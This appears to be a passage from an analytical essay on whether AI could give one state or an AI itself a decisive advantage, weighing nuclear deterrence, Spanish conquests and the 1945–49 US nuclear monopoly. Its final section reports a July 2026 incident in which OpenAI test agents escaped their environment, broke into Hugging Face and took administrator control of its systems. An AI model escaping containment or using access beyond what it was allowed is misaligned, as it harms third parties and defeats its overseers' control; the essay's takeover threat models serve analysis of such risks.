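A state that won the AI race would still face rivals with nuclear weapons. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that nuclear deterrence would still limit what the winner could demand, as long as its rivals could strike back after a nuclear attack.

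AI might remove that ability by helping a state find and destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build a missile defence good enough to stop the few weapons that survived an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues take these possibilities seriously, and distinguish an AI advantage that leaves nuclear deterrence in place from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn it.

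Submarines are probably the hardest weapons to destroy. Winter-Levy points out that they can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, that radar hardly works through seawater, and that nuclear submarines are so quiet that some have collided with one another. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. An attacker with an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines would destroy all ten only 60 per cent of the time.

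The defender would also respond, often cheaply. Decoys can play recordings of submarines, and netting over roads can hide mobile missile launchers. An AI might detect many of these tricks, but nobody can rehearse a first strike against the real target. A president who ordered one would have to risk the country on an AI's conclusion that it had found every weapon.

Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI progress gives one state an advantage faster than the others can adapt. If it does, there will be periods when the other states' weapons are vulnerable. Those states could easily see some changes, such as thousands of new sensors in the ocean. But if a state used AI only to make better use of intelligence it already collected, its rivals might not know anything had changed.

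This debate mostly concerns governments that use AI, and those governments have cities and populations to lose. Deterrence may work less well on an AI acting for itself. The AI might still have reason to avoid a nuclear war, which could destroy the power stations and chip factories it depended on. But a government can't easily threaten an opponent it hasn't identified, or one running on the government's own computers.

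### Pizarro and Cortés

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are a common example of a small force winning before its opponents could adapt. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a nation with the only superintelligence might be as overwhelming to its rivals as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs.

Francisco Pizarro's victory in Peru fits the argument best. On 16 November 1532, with 168 men, he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca, although an army of tens of thousands was camped nearby. Atahualpa had not expected an attack, and his commanders did little while the Spaniards held him. The Incas adapted later. When Manco Inca rebelled in 1536, his soldiers trapped Spanish cavalry in narrow valleys and rolled boulders down on them, destroying several relief columns. But by then, three and a half years after Cajamarca, the Spaniards had reinforcements and local allies, and they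 held the capital, Cuzco, through a long siege.

Hernán Cortés took longer to win. He landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and took the Aztec ruler Moctezuma hostage that November, but the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, the following summer. They adapted by tying captured swords to long poles for use against horses and planting stakes in the lake to stop Spanish boats. They still lost the city in August 1521, because they couldn't replace the many people smallpox had killed or break up Cortés's alliance with their local enemies, tens of thousands of whom were fighting alongside him.

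Both conquests support the view that a small force can bring down a much larger society, but neither Spaniard won through superior planning or weapons alone. Both benefited from local conflicts, and disease did much of the damage. An AI might also recruit human allies, as Karnofsky expects, but it couldn't count on a well-timed epidemic or civil war.

These are also the famous successes. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. In Chile the Mapuche, who had no emperor for the Spaniards to capture, learned to fight on horseback and killed two Spanish governors. One of their leaders, Lautaro, had learned Spanish methods as a governor's servant. Most Mapuche territory stayed independent until the nineteenth century.

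The Mapuche example suggests that an opponent with many separate centres of power is harder to defeat with a single attack. Today's world has nearly 200 governments, so capturing any one leader would not have the effect that capturing Atahualpa did. But those governments use much of the same software, so an attacker might be able to affect many of them at once.

### America's nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, but it didn't turn this lead into lasting dominance. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin despite the American monopoly, and the United States and its allies responded by flying in supplies. Spies inside the American programme helped the Soviets build a bomb, which they tested on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had thought the most likely date was mid-1953.

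The Soviets took four years to build their own atomic bomb after American bombs destroyed two cities. That gave the United States enough time to strike first, but Winter-Levy says that its leaders didn't think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and didn't want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor. Their nuclear monopoly also gave them limited power. Until 1948 they had at most a few dozen bombs, and the Soviet army could have advanced into Western Europe while the United States was using them.

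Bostrom thought the United States might have been able to use its nuclear lead to establish a single world authority, by force or negotiation. In his view, human governments hold back partly because they are uncertain, divided and unwilling to risk everything for more power, and an AI might have none of these limits. If he is right, the American example is poor evidence that an AI would show restraint. It is better evidence of how quickly an adversary can respond, because the Soviets built a bomb sooner than their rivals expected, even though they needed new mines, reactors and factories to do it.

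### Eleven days in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident provides one measure of how quickly people respond to AI agents. The dates below come from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* and Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

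| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 | The first action that investigators could recover |
| 11 | The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 | OpenAI discovered how the agents had got out and began revoking credentials |
| 20 | OpenAI realised that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face |

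The agents gained administrator control over several groups of Hugging Face's computers in under 13 hours, and Hugging Face needed about two days to remove them. OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own test until nine days later, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Dubach counts 17,613 recorded actions by the agents, an average of over 3,500 a day if they took place between 9 and 13 July.

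An AI would have finished before either company responded if it needed only a day, but not if it needed a month. This is a single case, though, and the agents were looking for answers to a test, not trying to take over anything. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found no malicious intent. An AI might have lasted longer if it tried to hide, or less time if it did obvious damage. Hugging Face also knows AI well, so a hospital or a water company might have needed much longer to respond.

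The two days also don't measure the full response time, because locking out one group of agents doesn't protect other companies from the next group. OpenAI warns in its technical report on the incident that attackers may start to use groups of autonomous agents deliberately. More cases would help, but the known ones may not be typical, because companies seldom publicise attacks they stop within minutes and nobody can record a response time for an attack they never discover.
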